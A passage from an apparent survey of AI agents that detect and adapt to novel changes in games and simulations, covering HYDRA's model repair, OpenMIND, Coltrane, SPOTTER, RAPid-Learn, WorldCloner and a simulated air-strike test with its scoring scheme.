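The other monitor is a neural network trained on about 15,000 normal shots to predict the points each shot will earn. A large error suggests a novelty. Mohan and colleagues measured how often this error was larger for a random novel shot than for a random normal one. Guessing would give 50%. The error was larger 91% of the time when gravity stopped acting on birds, and about 86% of the time for characters that turned objects into pigs or healed pigs. For a storm, a teleporter and a new foam block, it was larger only 53% to 54% of the time.

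HYDRA reports a novelty in Science Birds when it detects an unknown object, or when either of the other two monitors stays above its threshold for more than three levels in a row. This wait is consistent with HYDRA's results in the 2021 AIBIRDS competition, where it had the highest share of correctly detected trials but also the longest average delay. In CartPole++, HYDRA reports a novelty after a single game above the threshold.

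### The search for a repair

HYDRA changes its model with what its developers call model manipulation operators. Each operator adds a fixed amount to one number in the model or subtracts it. For the cart's mass, normally 1, the amount is 1. For the pole's length, normally 0.5, it is 0.1. A repair is a list of such changes, and HYDRA searches for one as follows:

1. Start with the empty repair, which leaves the model as it is.
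2. Take the most promising repair found so far and make new candidates by adding one more change to it.
3. For each candidate, apply the changes to the model, simulate the actions from the last game again and calculate the inconsistency score.
4. Stop if the best score is below the threshold. Otherwise, rank the candidates by a mix of their score and their number of changes, and return to step 2.

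Counting the changes steers the search toward small repairs. The resulting model predicts well enough but may not be the true one.

The number of candidates can grow quickly. The CartPole++ version can adjust 14 numbers up or down, so it has 28 operators. Ignoring order, there are about 36 million different repairs made up of nine changes. The search visits only some of them, but it has to simulate the game again for each one. HYDRA therefore also has a "focused" search, in which every change in a repair must use the same operator. That leaves 252 candidates with nine changes or fewer.

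### A repair with numbers

Suppose the cart in ordinary CartPole becomes ten times heavier. The pole starts upright and at rest, and the agent pushes the cart in the same direction for five steps, or a tenth of a second in total. The table shows the standard equations' predictions under several versions of the model, with inconsistency scores for $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Version of the model | Changes | Speed the pole gains from one push (degrees per second) | Inconsistency score |
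|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired, with a cart mass of 1 | 0 | 16.8 | 0.016 |
| Gravity raised by 1 | 1 | 16.8 | 0.016 |
| Cart mass 2 | 1 | 8.5 | 0.007 |
| Cart mass 5 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.002 |
| Cart mass 9 | 8 | 1.9 | 0.0002 |
| Cart mass 10 (correct) | 9 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Push force 1 instead of 10 | 9 | 1.7 | 0.00004 |

The unrepaired model scores above HYDRA's threshold of 0.009, so the search begins. Changing gravity barely affects the score because the pole is nearly upright. A cart mass of 2 brings the score below the threshold, so the search stops, although the real mass is 10. Over a longer stretch of play, the errors from a wrong mass grow, and the search has to go further.

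HYDRA found the right answer when it had records of whole games. One of its repairs added 9 to the cart's mass and changed nothing else, which gave a score of 0.0068. In some trials it needed several repairs after different games, each bringing the mass in its model closer to the true value.

A person can read such a repair and see what the agent believes has changed. But the repair can still give the wrong cause, as in the last row of the table, because a normal cart pushed with one tenth of the normal force moves almost exactly like the heavy cart pushed with normal force.

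### What HYDRA achieved in CartPole

HYDRA's developers ran these tests themselves, using public novelties they expected their method to handle. The results therefore show what repair can do under favorable conditions and don't measure performance on hidden novelties.

One experiment compared HYDRA with the same planner without repair and with two deep Q-learning networks, one fixed and one that continued training. Each agent played ten trials of 30 games, and the cart became ten times heavier after the seventh game. Before the change, all four agents had perfect or nearly perfect scores. Afterward, the planners fell to about 40% of the maximum score and the networks to about 20%. HYDRA returned to about 100% in as few as six games. The network that continued training had reached only about 40% after 300 games, ten times the length of a trial.

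HYDRA's speed comes partly from what its designers supplied. Unlike the network, it had a list of adjustable numbers that included the cart's mass, and the right mass was a whole number of steps from the starting value.

Other changes had very different effects on HYDRA:

| Change | Immediate effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes twice as strong | Score falls by 80% to 90% | Full recovery within a couple of games |
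| Pushes four times as strong | Score falls by 80% to 90% | Recovery within a few games, sometimes after a wrong first repair |
| Pole three or four times as long | Score falls | Recovery to a large extent |
| Gravity raised to 20 | Little effect | No attempt at repair |
| Gravity raised to 40 | Slightly lower score | One attempt at repair in 30% of trials |
| Gravity raised to 80 | Loss of control | Repeated attempts at repair, without recovery |

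When pushes became twice as strong, HYDRA estimated their force at 20 or 21, against a true value of 20. The results for gravity agree with Boult and colleagues' finding that moderate changes to it hardly matter. With gravity at 80, even a perfect model would not help if no available push can hold the pole up.

In *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version of the agent on ordinary CartPole. They lengthened the pole from 0.5 to 1.1 and, at the same time, changed either gravity or the cart's mass. The agent recovered in around 20 games. The paper's two example repairs each change only one number, one adding 0.3 to the pole's length and the other adding 1 to gravity. If those repairs came from these tests, the agent recovered even though its model was still wrong.

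### Science Birds and Polycraft

In Science Birds, the developers increased gravity after the seventh level, so the birds fell short. HYDRA could adjust its model's values for gravity, the birds' speed and the pigs' life points. Over five trials of 30 levels, its success rate dropped sharply and recovered by the 28th level, about 20 levels after the change, though some trials took much longer than others. HYDRA also failed some normal levels, because small errors in its model or its observations could make a shot miss. The test included no other agent for comparison.

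HYDRA has a simpler response for cases where its usual order of tasks is the problem. It normally shoots first at the pig it can reach with the lowest shot. In one novelty, hitting that pig made a wooden platform collapse, and the falling blocks shielded the other pig. HYDRA moved the first task on its list to the end, without working out why the old order failed. Its success rate then rose to about 50%, while a version that could not reorder tasks never passed a level again. The new order started with a harder shot, which HYDRA made only about half the time, and HYDRA had only two birds for two pigs.

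The Polycraft test used a helpful change, in which trees gave two, three or five times as many logs. HYDRA corrected its model after one game, because extra logs in the inventory are easy to count. Its average score rose from about 10,000 to about 15,000. Cutting a tree takes roughly 4,000 points off the score, so the gain is about what HYDRA would save by cutting one fewer tree. The planners in the gridworld tests gained little from changes that left their old plans working, but HYDRA benefited because it checks how many objects it gets as well as whether the action succeeds. This test also had no comparison agent.

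### OpenMIND: guesses and experiments

SIFT's agent, OpenMIND, also plans from a written model. After a surprise, it looks for a different way of acting that might work and tries it, whereas HYDRA looks for a number that would make its predictions correct.

The process starts with an unexpected observation, such as a failed action, a failure to find a plan, or an item of an unknown type. Musliner and colleagues describe two kinds of hypothesis. A novelty hypothesis is a broad guess about what has changed, for example that an unfamiliar item is a useful tool for some action. OpenMIND links it to a testable hypothesis, for example that the action will have a lower cost with the item in hand. It then carries out the action and checks the cost.

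In Polycraft, OpenMIND can break one tree with an axe, measure a lower cost, and from then on favor plans that use the axe. A similar test can show that an axe is not worth making from scratch.

OpenMIND had several other changes to try:

- If breaking a particular block keeps failing, it stops including that block in its plans.
- If a recipe does not work as shown, it tries rotating it.
- If something new is in the way, it removes it. With a fence around the trees, for example, OpenMIND breaks the fence and returns to its original goal.
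- If it can see nothing new and has no sensible goal left, it does anything it can. In one version of Angry Birds, no pigs were visible but the game had not ended, so it shot at whatever was there.

Removing the new object and trying any action at all are last resorts. Neither requires understanding the novelty, which Musliner and colleagues consider an advantage because the same tactics work in any domain. Removing an object is risky, though, because it might have helped the agent. OpenMIND may also retry a tactic that failed the first time, because it can work in a different situation.

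Musliner and colleagues say OpenMIND's results were generally improving in the program's evaluations at months 12 and 18. Its results in the two AIBIRDS competitions were mixed. Neither competition compared it with a version that had its hypotheses switched off, so those results don't show how much the hypotheses contributed.

The SIFT team's main lesson was that simple changes to planning operators routinely worked, even when the agent had no explanation for the novelty. The team also noticed that some random behavior would have got their agent past certain obstacles without any novelty detection. In one Angry Birds novelty, an awning got in the way, and an agent that varied its shots could have found one that worked by chance.

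### Where repair fails

**The repair operators cannot express the change.** HYDRA can change numbers in its model, but it cannot add a condition to an action or create a new process, so it cannot represent a rule that only an agent holding an axe can break trees. OpenMIND could avoid or prefer certain objects, but in 2021 its developers still listed changes to an action's effects as future work. One example is a block that yields several logs, which HYDRA handled by changing one number.

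Mohan and colleagues used an older list of eight types of novelty. They report that HYDRA could detect and accommodate two of them, changed attributes and global constraints, in at least one domain. It could also detect new classes of object and new interactions. Two of the remaining types had no examples in the three domains.

A missing operator can also lead to a misleading repair. Suppose a steady headwind slows the birds in Science Birds. HYDRA has no parameter for wind, but it could lower the birds' speed or raise gravity until its predictions fit the last few shots. The repaired model might then give wrong predictions for shots at a different angle.

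**Observations are noisy.** HYDRA's designers set a high threshold for Science Birds because their model of the game was already inaccurate, but a high threshold can hide real changes. HYDRA also cannot represent that a trader is now busy half the time, because PDDL+ has no chance outcomes. OpenMIND's developers wanted to add estimates of how often each action succeeds and to collect evidence over several tests before accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

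Several repairs can fit the same observations, but HYDRA keeps only the best one it finds. In *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, Hwang and Won (2026) tested keeping every repair that fits. They simulated 24 two-stage devices. Each stage has a hidden rule for which combinations of four on-off settings it accepts, and the controller starts with a wrong version of that rule. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed corrections based on six observations per stage.

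One controller relied entirely on the proposed corrections. Another gave them half the weight and spread the other half evenly over all the rules that fit. The second controller's costs were 2.14% lower.

Keeping alternatives also lets an agent calculate whether a test is worth its price. In one task, a backup that always worked cost 8. A cheaper route cost 3.25 if both stages accepted it, but the controller gave the second stage only a 27.8% chance of doing so, so the backup looked better. Testing that stage cost 1. If the test succeeded, the expected cost would fall from 8 to 3.41, because some doubt about the first stage remained. The expected net saving was therefore

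$$0.278 \times (8 - 3.41) - 1 \approx 0.28$$

The controller ran the test, which succeeded, for a total cost of 4.25. A controller that gave equal weight to every rule that fit took the lower-cost route without testing, for a total cost of 3.25. Over repeated tasks, relying on equal weights and ordinary experience also had a lower total cost than favoring the language model's repair and running tests. Hwang and Won used small artificial devices, so the size of these differences may not carry over to other domains.

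A test has no value if the same choice is best whatever the result. For example, an agent balancing a pole on a cart may be unable to tell whether the cart has become heavier or its pushes have become weaker. It doesn't need to find out to balance the pole, because both repairs to its model lead to nearly the same pushes. It would need to know if it had to explain the change to an engineer.

The search is too slow. For the heavy cart, HYDRA's general search took 19 seconds on a laptop, and the focused one averaged 1.34 seconds. A richer model gives the agent more to adjust, but it also slows planning and each simulated game. HYDRA's designers limited the search by choosing the adjustable numbers and the size of each step in advance, so they had to guess what might change.

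The focused search saves time by assuming that the novelty has a single cause. Mohan and colleagues defend this assumption with the argument, taken from machine diagnosis, that two independent parts rarely fail at once. Each SAIL-ON trial also had at most one novelty. But a single novelty can change several numbers, as in the earlier CartPole tests, and a focused search can then correct only one of them.

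## Learning new rules and skills after a change

HYDRA, the agent built by Mohan and colleagues, could correct numbers in its model but could not add new rules. Some other agents could add rules. Others left most of their model unchanged and learned a new skill through practice. Adding a rule usually takes much less practice than learning a skill, but an agent can write rules only in the language its designers gave it.

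### How Coltrane writes new rules

At a 2022 symposium, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues presented an early version of the Coltrane agent in *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*. Coltrane describes its world with probabilistic programs, which include chance events and let it calculate how likely an observation is.

The programs form layers, each of which predicts the layer below. For a die, the lowest layer holds the rolls, the second holds the probability of each number, and the third holds the type of die, such as one with small whole numbers on its faces. The top layer can generate other types, such as a die whose faces send the player to a square. A roll of 8 rules out every hypothesis in which the highest number is 6, and a roll of "Go to Boardwalk" rules out ordinary dice. A loaded die takes longer to detect, because any single roll could have come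 from a fair one.

Coltrane keeps only a few hypotheses at a time and uses Bayes' rule to update its confidence in each. Because these updates cannot show that all the hypotheses are wrong, Coltrane also tests statistically whether any of them still explains the observations. If none does, it reports a novelty and starts program synthesis, the automatic writing of new programs.

Coltrane starts from the program that has just failed and makes small changes to it, and larger ones only when further observations require them. Its designers assumed that a novelty in a familiar game will usually be a small change to the rules. By contrast, most program synthesis searches a whole language for the program that best fits the data.

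Suppose the price of Boardwalk doubles from $400 to $800. The change might apply to Boardwalk alone, to both blue properties, to every property on that side of the board, or to the whole board. It might affect only the purchase price, the purchase and mortgage prices, or every amount connected with the property. Coltrane combines these possibilities into 12 hypotheses. If somebody then buys Park Place for the usual $350, that purchase rules out nine of them. The remaining three concern Boardwalk alone, and the next rent paid there will show whether the rents have changed too.

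Coltrane can draw a broad conclusion from a few observations. If all hotel rents have doubled, for example, it can start racing to build hotels before it has seen every rent. Changes to the board are harder to work out. When a player lands on an unexpected square, the cause could be an added square, a missing one or a swap, and Coltrane sometimes keeps thousands of hypotheses before it can narrow them down. Its developers also did not let it inspect the board, so it could discover a new property only when a player landed there.

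In Polycraft, Coltrane can change the effect or cost of an action. It can also split an action in two, for example by creating a separate version of "break" that applies when the agent holds an axe.

The early version depended heavily on its designers, who built separate layers of programs for dice, cards, prices, colors and the board. They had not yet written the part that would represent dice with instructions on their faces. *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general version, which makes small changes to programs written in a traditional programming language. These programs describe how the world moves from one state to the next. The designers did not have to anticipate particular novelties.

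### How Coltrane finds a new strategy

Knowing the new rule is not always enough. If every player starts Monopoly with $200 instead of $1,500, the change is obvious, but an agent that has learned when to buy property in the normal game has never faced that opening. Coltrane works out its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible futures in the agent's model:

1. Starting from the present situation, the search follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not fully explored.
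2. It adds a new move from there.
3. It plays on from that move using a simple policy, such as random moves.
4. It uses the result to update its estimate of every move that led there.

In the standard version of the method that Coltrane uses, the search chooses the move $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{R}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

$\bar{R}_i$ is the average result of the move so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the number of visits to the position, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves the search has rarely tried. Since the simulated games follow the revised rules, a strategy that used to be poor can start to win.

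Monopoly games are too long to simulate to the end, so Loyall and colleagues stopped each simulation after 100 game actions, or 10 to 20 turns, and used a precomputed table to estimate each player's expected income minus payments. They also added rules of thumb to the search, such as keeping a cash reserve and trading for groups of properties with high rents relative to their prices.

These heuristics use the same facts that Coltrane revises after a novelty. If the price of the red properties falls to a quarter of what it was and their rent rises tenfold, their ratio of rent to price becomes 40 times as high, so the heuristic favors them without anyone rewriting it. According to an overview by Holder and colleagues, the search in the 2025 version also finds new heuristics and new weights for the features it uses to judge positions.

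### Coltrane's results

In 2022, Coltrane's developers tested 11 Monopoly novelties of their own. They played 100 games of each with novelty detection on and 100 with it off. The table shows seven of the novelties.

| Change | Games needed to characterize it | Wins, detection off | Wins, detection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red properties cost a quarter as much and charge ten times the rent | 2 | 43 | 64 |
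| Boardwalk takes up ten squares | 4 | 39 | 61 |
| Rents rise on Indiana Avenue | 2 | 34 | 45 |
| Railroads cost 4.5 times as much | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| The dice are loaded | 25 | 52 | 50 |
| Boardwalk and Park Place swap places | 2 | 45 | 40 |
| Repair cards cost more | Never | 45 | 38 |

Across all 11 novelties, Coltrane won 545 of 1,100 games with detection on and 484 with it off. The first two rows account for 43 of the 61 extra wins and are the only statistically significant individual results. Without them, the totals are 420 and 402 wins out of 900, a difference that could easily be chance.

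The individual figures are noisy. Coltrane never detected the change to the repair cards, so turning detection on should have made almost no difference, yet Coltrane won seven fewer games with it on. Coltrane needed only two games to characterize the swap of Boardwalk and Park Place, but the swap gave it little to exploit.

An independent evaluator then ran about 120 trials of 20 games each, with novelties that the developers had not seen. Coltrane reported a novelty in 66% of the games that contained one. When it detected the change, it took an average of 0.32 games to do so. It won 50.0% of games before the novelty and 51.8% afterwards, about three times as many as each of its three opponents.

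The evaluator had written these opponents to handle the novelties, so their confusion does not explain Coltrane's success. The result is good evidence that Coltrane kept playing well, but the rise of 1.8 percentage points is only half the standard error, so it is no evidence of improvement. The result also does not show how much the new rules helped, because only the developers' own tests included a comparison with detection switched off.

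Polycraft went worse. In a similar blind test, Coltrane detected 64% of the novelties, nearly always in the first novel game or not at all, and finished the pogo stick in only 34% of the novel games. The developers' own tests suggest some reasons. Coltrane detected all eight of their Polycraft novelties, and its scores over the last ten games varied enormously:

| Change | Score (about 173,000 in the normal game) |
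|---|---|
| The agent starts with an axe | 178,000 |
| Axes lie on the ground | 171,000 |
| The agent receives a recipe for an axe | 163,000 |
| Some trees make rubber cheaper to collect | 62,000 |
| A fence surrounds the trees | 0 |
| The outer wall consists of a different block | 0 |

The last change had no bearing on the task, so an agent could have ignored the wall without doing any worse. Coltrane probably failed because it formed hypotheses about many unfamiliar wall blocks and its planner ran out of time. It failed with the fence because it moved by using a teleport command in the simulator.

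For the 2025 version, Loyall and colleagues report a formal external evaluation and their own demonstrations, in which Coltrane recovered its earlier performance and sometimes exceeded it. They demonstrated changes in Monopoly and ViZDoom. ViZDoom is a useful addition because an enemy can interrupt the agent while it is still working out what has changed.

### The Tufts architecture

Coltrane searches for a rule and then for a plan. The architecture that Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues at Tufts published in 2024 can also resort to learning by practice. It starts from a symbolic planner and begins learning when events differ from the planner's predictions, for example when an action does not have its expected effect.

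The architecture can then respond in several ways. *AI capable of handling the unexpected*, a Tufts news article by Birsen, lists the main ones as counterfactual reasoning, which means considering hypothetical scenarios, and reinforcement learning. When a trader refuses to trade, for example, the agent could consider whether the trade would have worked from another square and then test the idea. If no hypothesis helps, it can explore and learn the missing action by trial and error. Reasoning takes fewer attempts when it works, since one successful test may be enough, but trial and error can find solutions that the agent's model cannot represent.

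The architecture also includes computer vision, which can detect something new before any action fails. This is useful for noticing helpful novelties, such as the chest of ingredients that the hybrid agents in NovelGym never learned to use. But vision also produces false alarms, which were frequent in the NovelCraft tests, and an agent that investigated every one would waste much of its time.

Eric Kildebeck and Stephen Goss of the University of Texas at Dallas evaluated the agent in Polycraft, using novelties that were hidden from the team that built it. Birsen reports that the agents completed their tasks efficiently despite the changes. An agent's overall success rate does not show which of its parts was responsible, because practice may work on a change where reasoning fails, and vice versa.

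### SPOTTER: inventing an action when no plan exists

*SPOTTER* (Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier agent, developed by researchers at Tufts and SIFT, whose planner cannot find any plan because its model is missing an action.

Their agent has to unlock a door in a gridworld, but a ball stands directly in front of it. The planner can send the agent to an object, pick things up, put them down and use a key. It does not represent individual squares, so it has no way to plan "move the ball out of the way". The agent can still do this with low-level movements, and SPOTTER turns those movements into a new planning operator as follows:

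1. The planner searches for a plan and finds none.
2. The agent explores with low-level actions, at first more or less at random. After each one, the planner checks whether it can now reach the goal.
3. Eventually the agent happens to move the ball away from the door. The planner finds a plan: go to the key, pick it up, go to the door and use the key.
4. SPOTTER works backwards through the plan to find the facts that must hold before it can begin. They include that the agent's hands are free, that the key is in the room and that nothing blocks the door.
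5. These facts become a subgoal. A separate reinforcement learner receives a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise.
6. Once the learner can reach the subgoal consistently, SPOTTER works out the conditions under which the skill succeeds. It then adds the skill to the planning domain model, with those conditions as preconditions and the subgoal as its effects.

Step 4 uses an operation called regression. If $\sigma$ is the set of facts needed after operator $o$, the facts needed before it are

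$$\mathrm{pre}(o) \cup (\sigma \setminus \mathrm{eff}(o))$$

SPOTTER works backward from the end of the plan to the beginning. At each step, it removes the facts that the operator will bring about and adds the operator's preconditions. Every intermediate result also becomes a possible subgoal.

In step 6, SPOTTER looks for sets of facts from which the skill is reliable. The learner stores a value $q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. If $S_P$ is the set of states in which the facts $P$ hold, SPOTTER accepts $P$ as preconditions when

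$$\frac{1}{|S_P|}\sum_{s \in S_P} \max_a q(s,a) > 0.9$$

Each further step before the reward reduces its value by 1%, so a state passes this threshold if the agent can reliably reach the subgoal within about 11 moves. Because the test uses an average, a skill could pass even if it failed from nearly a tenth of the states that satisfy its preconditions, and the planner would treat it as reliable in all of them.

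Sarathy and colleagues ran SPOTTER through a sequence of three puzzles ten times. In the first, the agent only had to fetch the key and open the door, which the planner could nearly always do. The second added the ball, and SPOTTER learned the missing operator within the 20,000 games allowed. Three versions of ordinary Q-learning needed about 800,000 to 1,000,000 games to converge, even though two of them had the same high-level actions as SPOTTER.

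The third puzzle still had the ball, but the agent's goal was now to reach a square in the far corner of the next room. SPOTTER used its new operator to plan for this goal without further learning. A policy learned only for opening the door would not transfer as easily, because all its rewards came from the old goal.

More practice also made the operator more general. In a separate run of 50,000 games on the second puzzle, one learner found 9,049 different sets of preconditions, all by game 29,500. Later sets tended to be shorter and to replace earlier ones, so an agent that adopts the first acceptable version may get a skill that applies in fewer situations than it could.

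SPOTTER's skill is labelled "move the ball out of the way" in the planner, but it is only a table of moves for particular squares and would no longer work if the door shifted by one square. To find preconditions, SPOTTER examines every state it has visited, which is impractical in worlds with continuous positions. The puzzles also had no random outcomes. Ordinary reinforcement learning eventually beats SPOTTER on any single puzzle, because the quickest route does not always pass through SPOTTER's subgoals.

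### RAPid-Learn: a skill for the step that failed

SPOTTER starts learning mainly because it has no plan, whereas the agent in *RAPid-Learn* normally has one and practices only the step that failed. It does not write a new rule for the planner, which keeps its old model and produces the same plan in the next game. The agent therefore tries the old action first and switches to the learned skill when that fails again. Not writing a rule avoids SPOTTER's long search for preconditions, but it also means the planner cannot combine the skill with other actions in a plan for a different goal.

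To shorten practice, two of the three versions use what the agent knows about the novelty. They sometimes begin by planning a route to a randomly chosen new object and exploring there. They also favor new actions and the action that failed. One version adjusts the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that its policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \pi(a \mid s) \pm c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}}$$

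Here $t$ is the current step and $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action. The sign is plus for the favored actions and minus for all others. The bonus, the same kind Coltrane's tree search uses, shrinks as the agent tries an action more often. The third version explores without this guidance.

The guidance assumes that the agent can list what is new. If an axe appears and the agent can no longer break trees by hand, visiting the axe is useful. But if trees now break only when the agent faces north, there is no new object to visit and no new action to try. The agent can still favor the failed action, but it has to search without any other guidance.

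### WorldCloner: practicing in an imagined world

WorldCloner, the agent in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, does some of its practice in a model of the environment, whereas SPOTTER and RAPid-Learn practice only in the real one. It has a neural network that chooses actions and a separate set of symbolic rules that predict what each action will do. The agent learns these rules from the normal environment before any novelty appears.

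When an observation breaks a rule, WorldCloner treats this as a sign of novelty and revises the rule. It then uses the revised rules as a simulator, retraining the network on both imagined and real sequences of actions. It relies on its policy before a change and more on its rules afterwards. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the same design, in which the rules do not depend on how the policy works. Researchers can therefore combine the rules with other learning methods that use the same observations.

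For example, a yellow key might open a door in a gridworld until a change makes the blue key open it instead. The agent can detect the change quickly because its first failed attempt contradicts a rule, but the failure shows only that the yellow key no longer works. The agent still has to try the blue key in the actual environment before its rules can predict that the blue key opens the door. After that, the agent can use imagined practice to train its policy to fetch the blue key from anywhere in the room.

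WorldCloner therefore reduces the real practice an agent needs after a discovery, but not the exploration needed to make one. Like the planners, it can miss a helpful change that never makes a prediction fail. A wrongly revised rule would also make its imagined practice misleading. Goel and colleagues wrote in their NovelGym paper that WorldCloner was tested on a simple task without the long sequences of actions found in crafting.

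### What the practice costs

The developers measured experience in different units and on different tasks, so only large differences mean much.

| Agent | Change or missing knowledge | Experience needed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coltrane | Most changes to prices or the board in Monopoly | 2 to 4 games | None for the same measure |
| RAPid-Learn | Five changes to a crafting gridworld | 1,300 to 37,300 steps | 68,600 to 808,000 steps for transfer learning, where it settled |
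| SPOTTER | No operator for moving a ball | Up to 20,000 games | 800,000 to 1,000,000 games for Q-learning |

WorldCloner trains its policy with PPO. Training on imagined experience is meant to replace many of the environment steps that an ordinary PPO agent needed in the NovGrid demonstration.

SPOTTER took 20,000 games to learn its operator, 200 times as many as a full Polycraft trial contains, so it could not have learned it during a trial. RAPid-Learn came much closer to a practical amount of experience, but it had less to learn because its planner already knew every other step. Coltrane needed the fewest games, but a game of Monopoly contains many purchases, rents and dice rolls, each of which can rule out hypotheses. Coltrane also had the concepts it needed to express the answer, whereas its early version could not have represented a die with instructions on its faces, however many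 observations it made.

A skill that takes a long time to learn can still be worth learning if the agent uses it often. SPOTTER learned its operator in the second puzzle and reused it in the third without having to learn it again. SAIL-ON's trials gave agents little credit for such reuse, because the evaluators reset every agent before the next novelty.

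## Testing agents in a military simulation

DARPA required a defense application because it expected military use of AI to become widespread in decision support, teamwork between people and machines, and autonomous systems. In its solicitation, DARPA argued that military operations typically involve novel situations, so any AI used in them has to recognize novelty and respond to it well. Good results in Monopoly or Angry Birds would not show that an agent could do this in a military operation.

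The government team was responsible for building the novelty generator, running the final test, and adapting the agents to the military domain with code and support from their developers. An agent's result would therefore depend partly on how well the team had adapted it.

### Scenario Zero

Chadwick and colleagues used simulation because military records are often too few or too unreliable to train a model on. In their first scenario, Scenario Zero, a fighter jet attacks an ammunition store near two missile launchers. The AI agent has complete control of the jet and must finish within an unspecified time limit.

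CUBRC, a research organization in Buffalo, New York, supplied software called SOLVE that sets up and runs missions in existing military simulators. A mission is called a battle and a sequence of battles is called a campaign, corresponding to instances and trials in the other domains. SOLVE can vary a battle's starting conditions, for example by placing an aircraft at random within a box. A novelty is a variation that begins after a set number of battles, so the agent has to distinguish a lasting change from the usual random variation between battles.

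Chadwick and colleagues listed possible changes to Scenario Zero for each of the eight types of novelty, using the older list, which had rules instead of environments.

| Type | Example in Scenario Zero |
|---|---|
| Objects | A town or embassy that the jet must not hit stands nearby |
| Agents | The ammunition store gains an armed defender |
| Actions | One of the launchers becomes a decoy |
| Relations | A launcher is in more difficult terrain or closer to a protected building |
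| Interactions | The store or a launcher becomes harder to destroy |
| Rules | Every unit takes extra time to carry out an order to fire |
| Goals | A launcher stops defending the store and hunts the jet |
| Events | An enemy fighter arrives midway through the mission |

They considered changes that would help the jet unimportant and left them out, though researchers tested such changes in other SAIL-ON domains. They also found few meaningful examples of the last three types in such a simple scenario and planned a richer one.

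### Half a point for turning back

Each battle earns one of three scores:

| Result | Target | Friendly losses | Time limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Destroyed | None | Met | 1 |
| Abort | Not destroyed | None | Met | 0.5 |
| Fail | Not destroyed | At least one, unless the failure is due to time | Exceeded, unless the failure is due to losses | 0 |

The half point rewards an agent that notices a danger it cannot overcome and brings the jet home. If only destroyed targets counted, that agent would score the same as one that lost the jet.

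The scheme also determines how much risk an agent should take to maximize its score. If an agent attacks with a probability $p$ of winning and otherwise fails, its expected score is $p$, while aborting earns 0.5. It should therefore attack whenever it has a better than even chance of winning, even if it would lose almost one jet for every target destroyed. A commander might want much better odds. The scheme also has no score for a battle in which the jet destroys the target but doesn't survive.

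Chadwick and colleagues treat a win as a sign that the agent has correctly detected and characterized the novelty, and an abort as a sign that it understood enough to turn back. Both inferences are unreliable, because an agent can win by luck, and one that aborts every mission would score 0.5 without detecting any novelty. The researchers also planned to use SAIL-ON's separate measures of detection and reaction, which would expose both cases.

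### Adapting a game-playing planner

*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, by James Chao and colleagues, tests HYDRA in a related military task. HYDRA is the planning agent that corrects numbers in its model when its predictions fail. The paper first appeared in 2023, and a fuller version followed in 2024. The researchers included people from the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific and HYDRA's development team.

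The mission is based on the film *Top Gun: Maverick*, in which aircraft cooperate to destroy a defended target. In the simulation, the target is a radar station, and the area also contains a missile launcher, other radars, a chemical store and a command post. A surveillance drone automatically locates the enemy units at the start of each battle.

The simulator is AFSIM (Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling). In it, missiles sometimes miss, sensors can fail, and aircraft move continuously through space and time. HYDRA's planner needs separate steps, so the researchers divided the map into cells about 25 km across and gave each aircraft five actions. An aircraft can move one cell north, south, east or west, or fire at a target up to one cell away (the real weapon has a range of 28 km).

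The planning domain model includes an event in which the launcher shoots down any aircraft that comes too close. If the launcher is at column $s_{\text{col}}$ and row $s_{\text{row}}$, and the aircraft is at $p_{\text{col}}$ and $p_{\text{row}}$, the event happens when

$$|s_{\text{col}} - p_{\text{col}}| + |s_{\text{row}} - p_{\text{row}}| \leq s_r$$

where $s_r$ is the missile range in cells, normally 2. An aircraft one column and one row away is within range, while one two columns and one row away is safe. If HYDRA raises $s_r$ to 4, the planner has to find a route that stays at least five cells away by this count.

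Other software turns the plan into flight instructions. It converts each cell's center into a latitude and longitude and schedules the aircraft 18 seconds apart to prevent collisions. At 536 meters per second, that keeps them a little more than five nautical miles apart.

Having several aircraft in the air also interfered with HYDRA's method of detecting novelty. In the games, HYDRA compared predicted and observed states step by step. In the military simulator, one aircraft may complete several actions before another completes its first, so the intermediate states in the plan may never occur. For the 2024 version, Chao and colleagues therefore compared only the final state of the battle with the expected one. They weighted the differences by importance, with a penalty of 10 for a lost aircraft.

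This made the comparison workable but discarded information about when and where the mission went wrong. For example, an aircraft shot down by a long-range missile can look the same at the end of a battle as one shot down by an enemy fighter.

HYDRA's planning language, its general-purpose planner and its search for small repairs carried over from the games. The researchers had to write the military model, the grid, the scheduling rules and the weights by hand. They also chose what HYDRA could change in its model:

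- the location of bad-weather zones
- the location of no-fly zones
- whether a protected building is close enough to a target to be hit
- the range of each enemy weapon
- the number of hits an enemy unit can survive.

HYDRA needed an extra mechanism for weather because a storm anywhere along the route could explain why an aircraft failed to arrive. HYDRA records which locations it has already tried so that it doesn't keep returning to the same wrong explanation.

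HYDRA also makes its repairs only after a battle. It schedules every action at the start and receives no feedback during the mission, so it can coordinate several aircraft but cannot change the plan partway through to save one.

### A longer missile range

The 2023 test had 20 battles. From the second battle onward, the launcher's range was 90 km instead of 40 km. The target was about 90 km from the launcher, and the aircraft could fire at it from 28 km away, so a safe attack was still possible.

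| Result after the change | Baseline | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| Battles won | 79% | 95% |
| Battles in which the agent detected the change | 0% | 95% |

The baseline won 15 of the 19 changed battles and lost its aircraft in the other four. (One passage in the 2023 version says it failed 37% of the time, but these counts give 21%.) It kept flying into the missile's new range and usually survived. Under Chadwick and colleagues' scoring, it would have averaged about 0.79, well above the 0.5 an agent would get by turning back every time, even though it never detected the danger.

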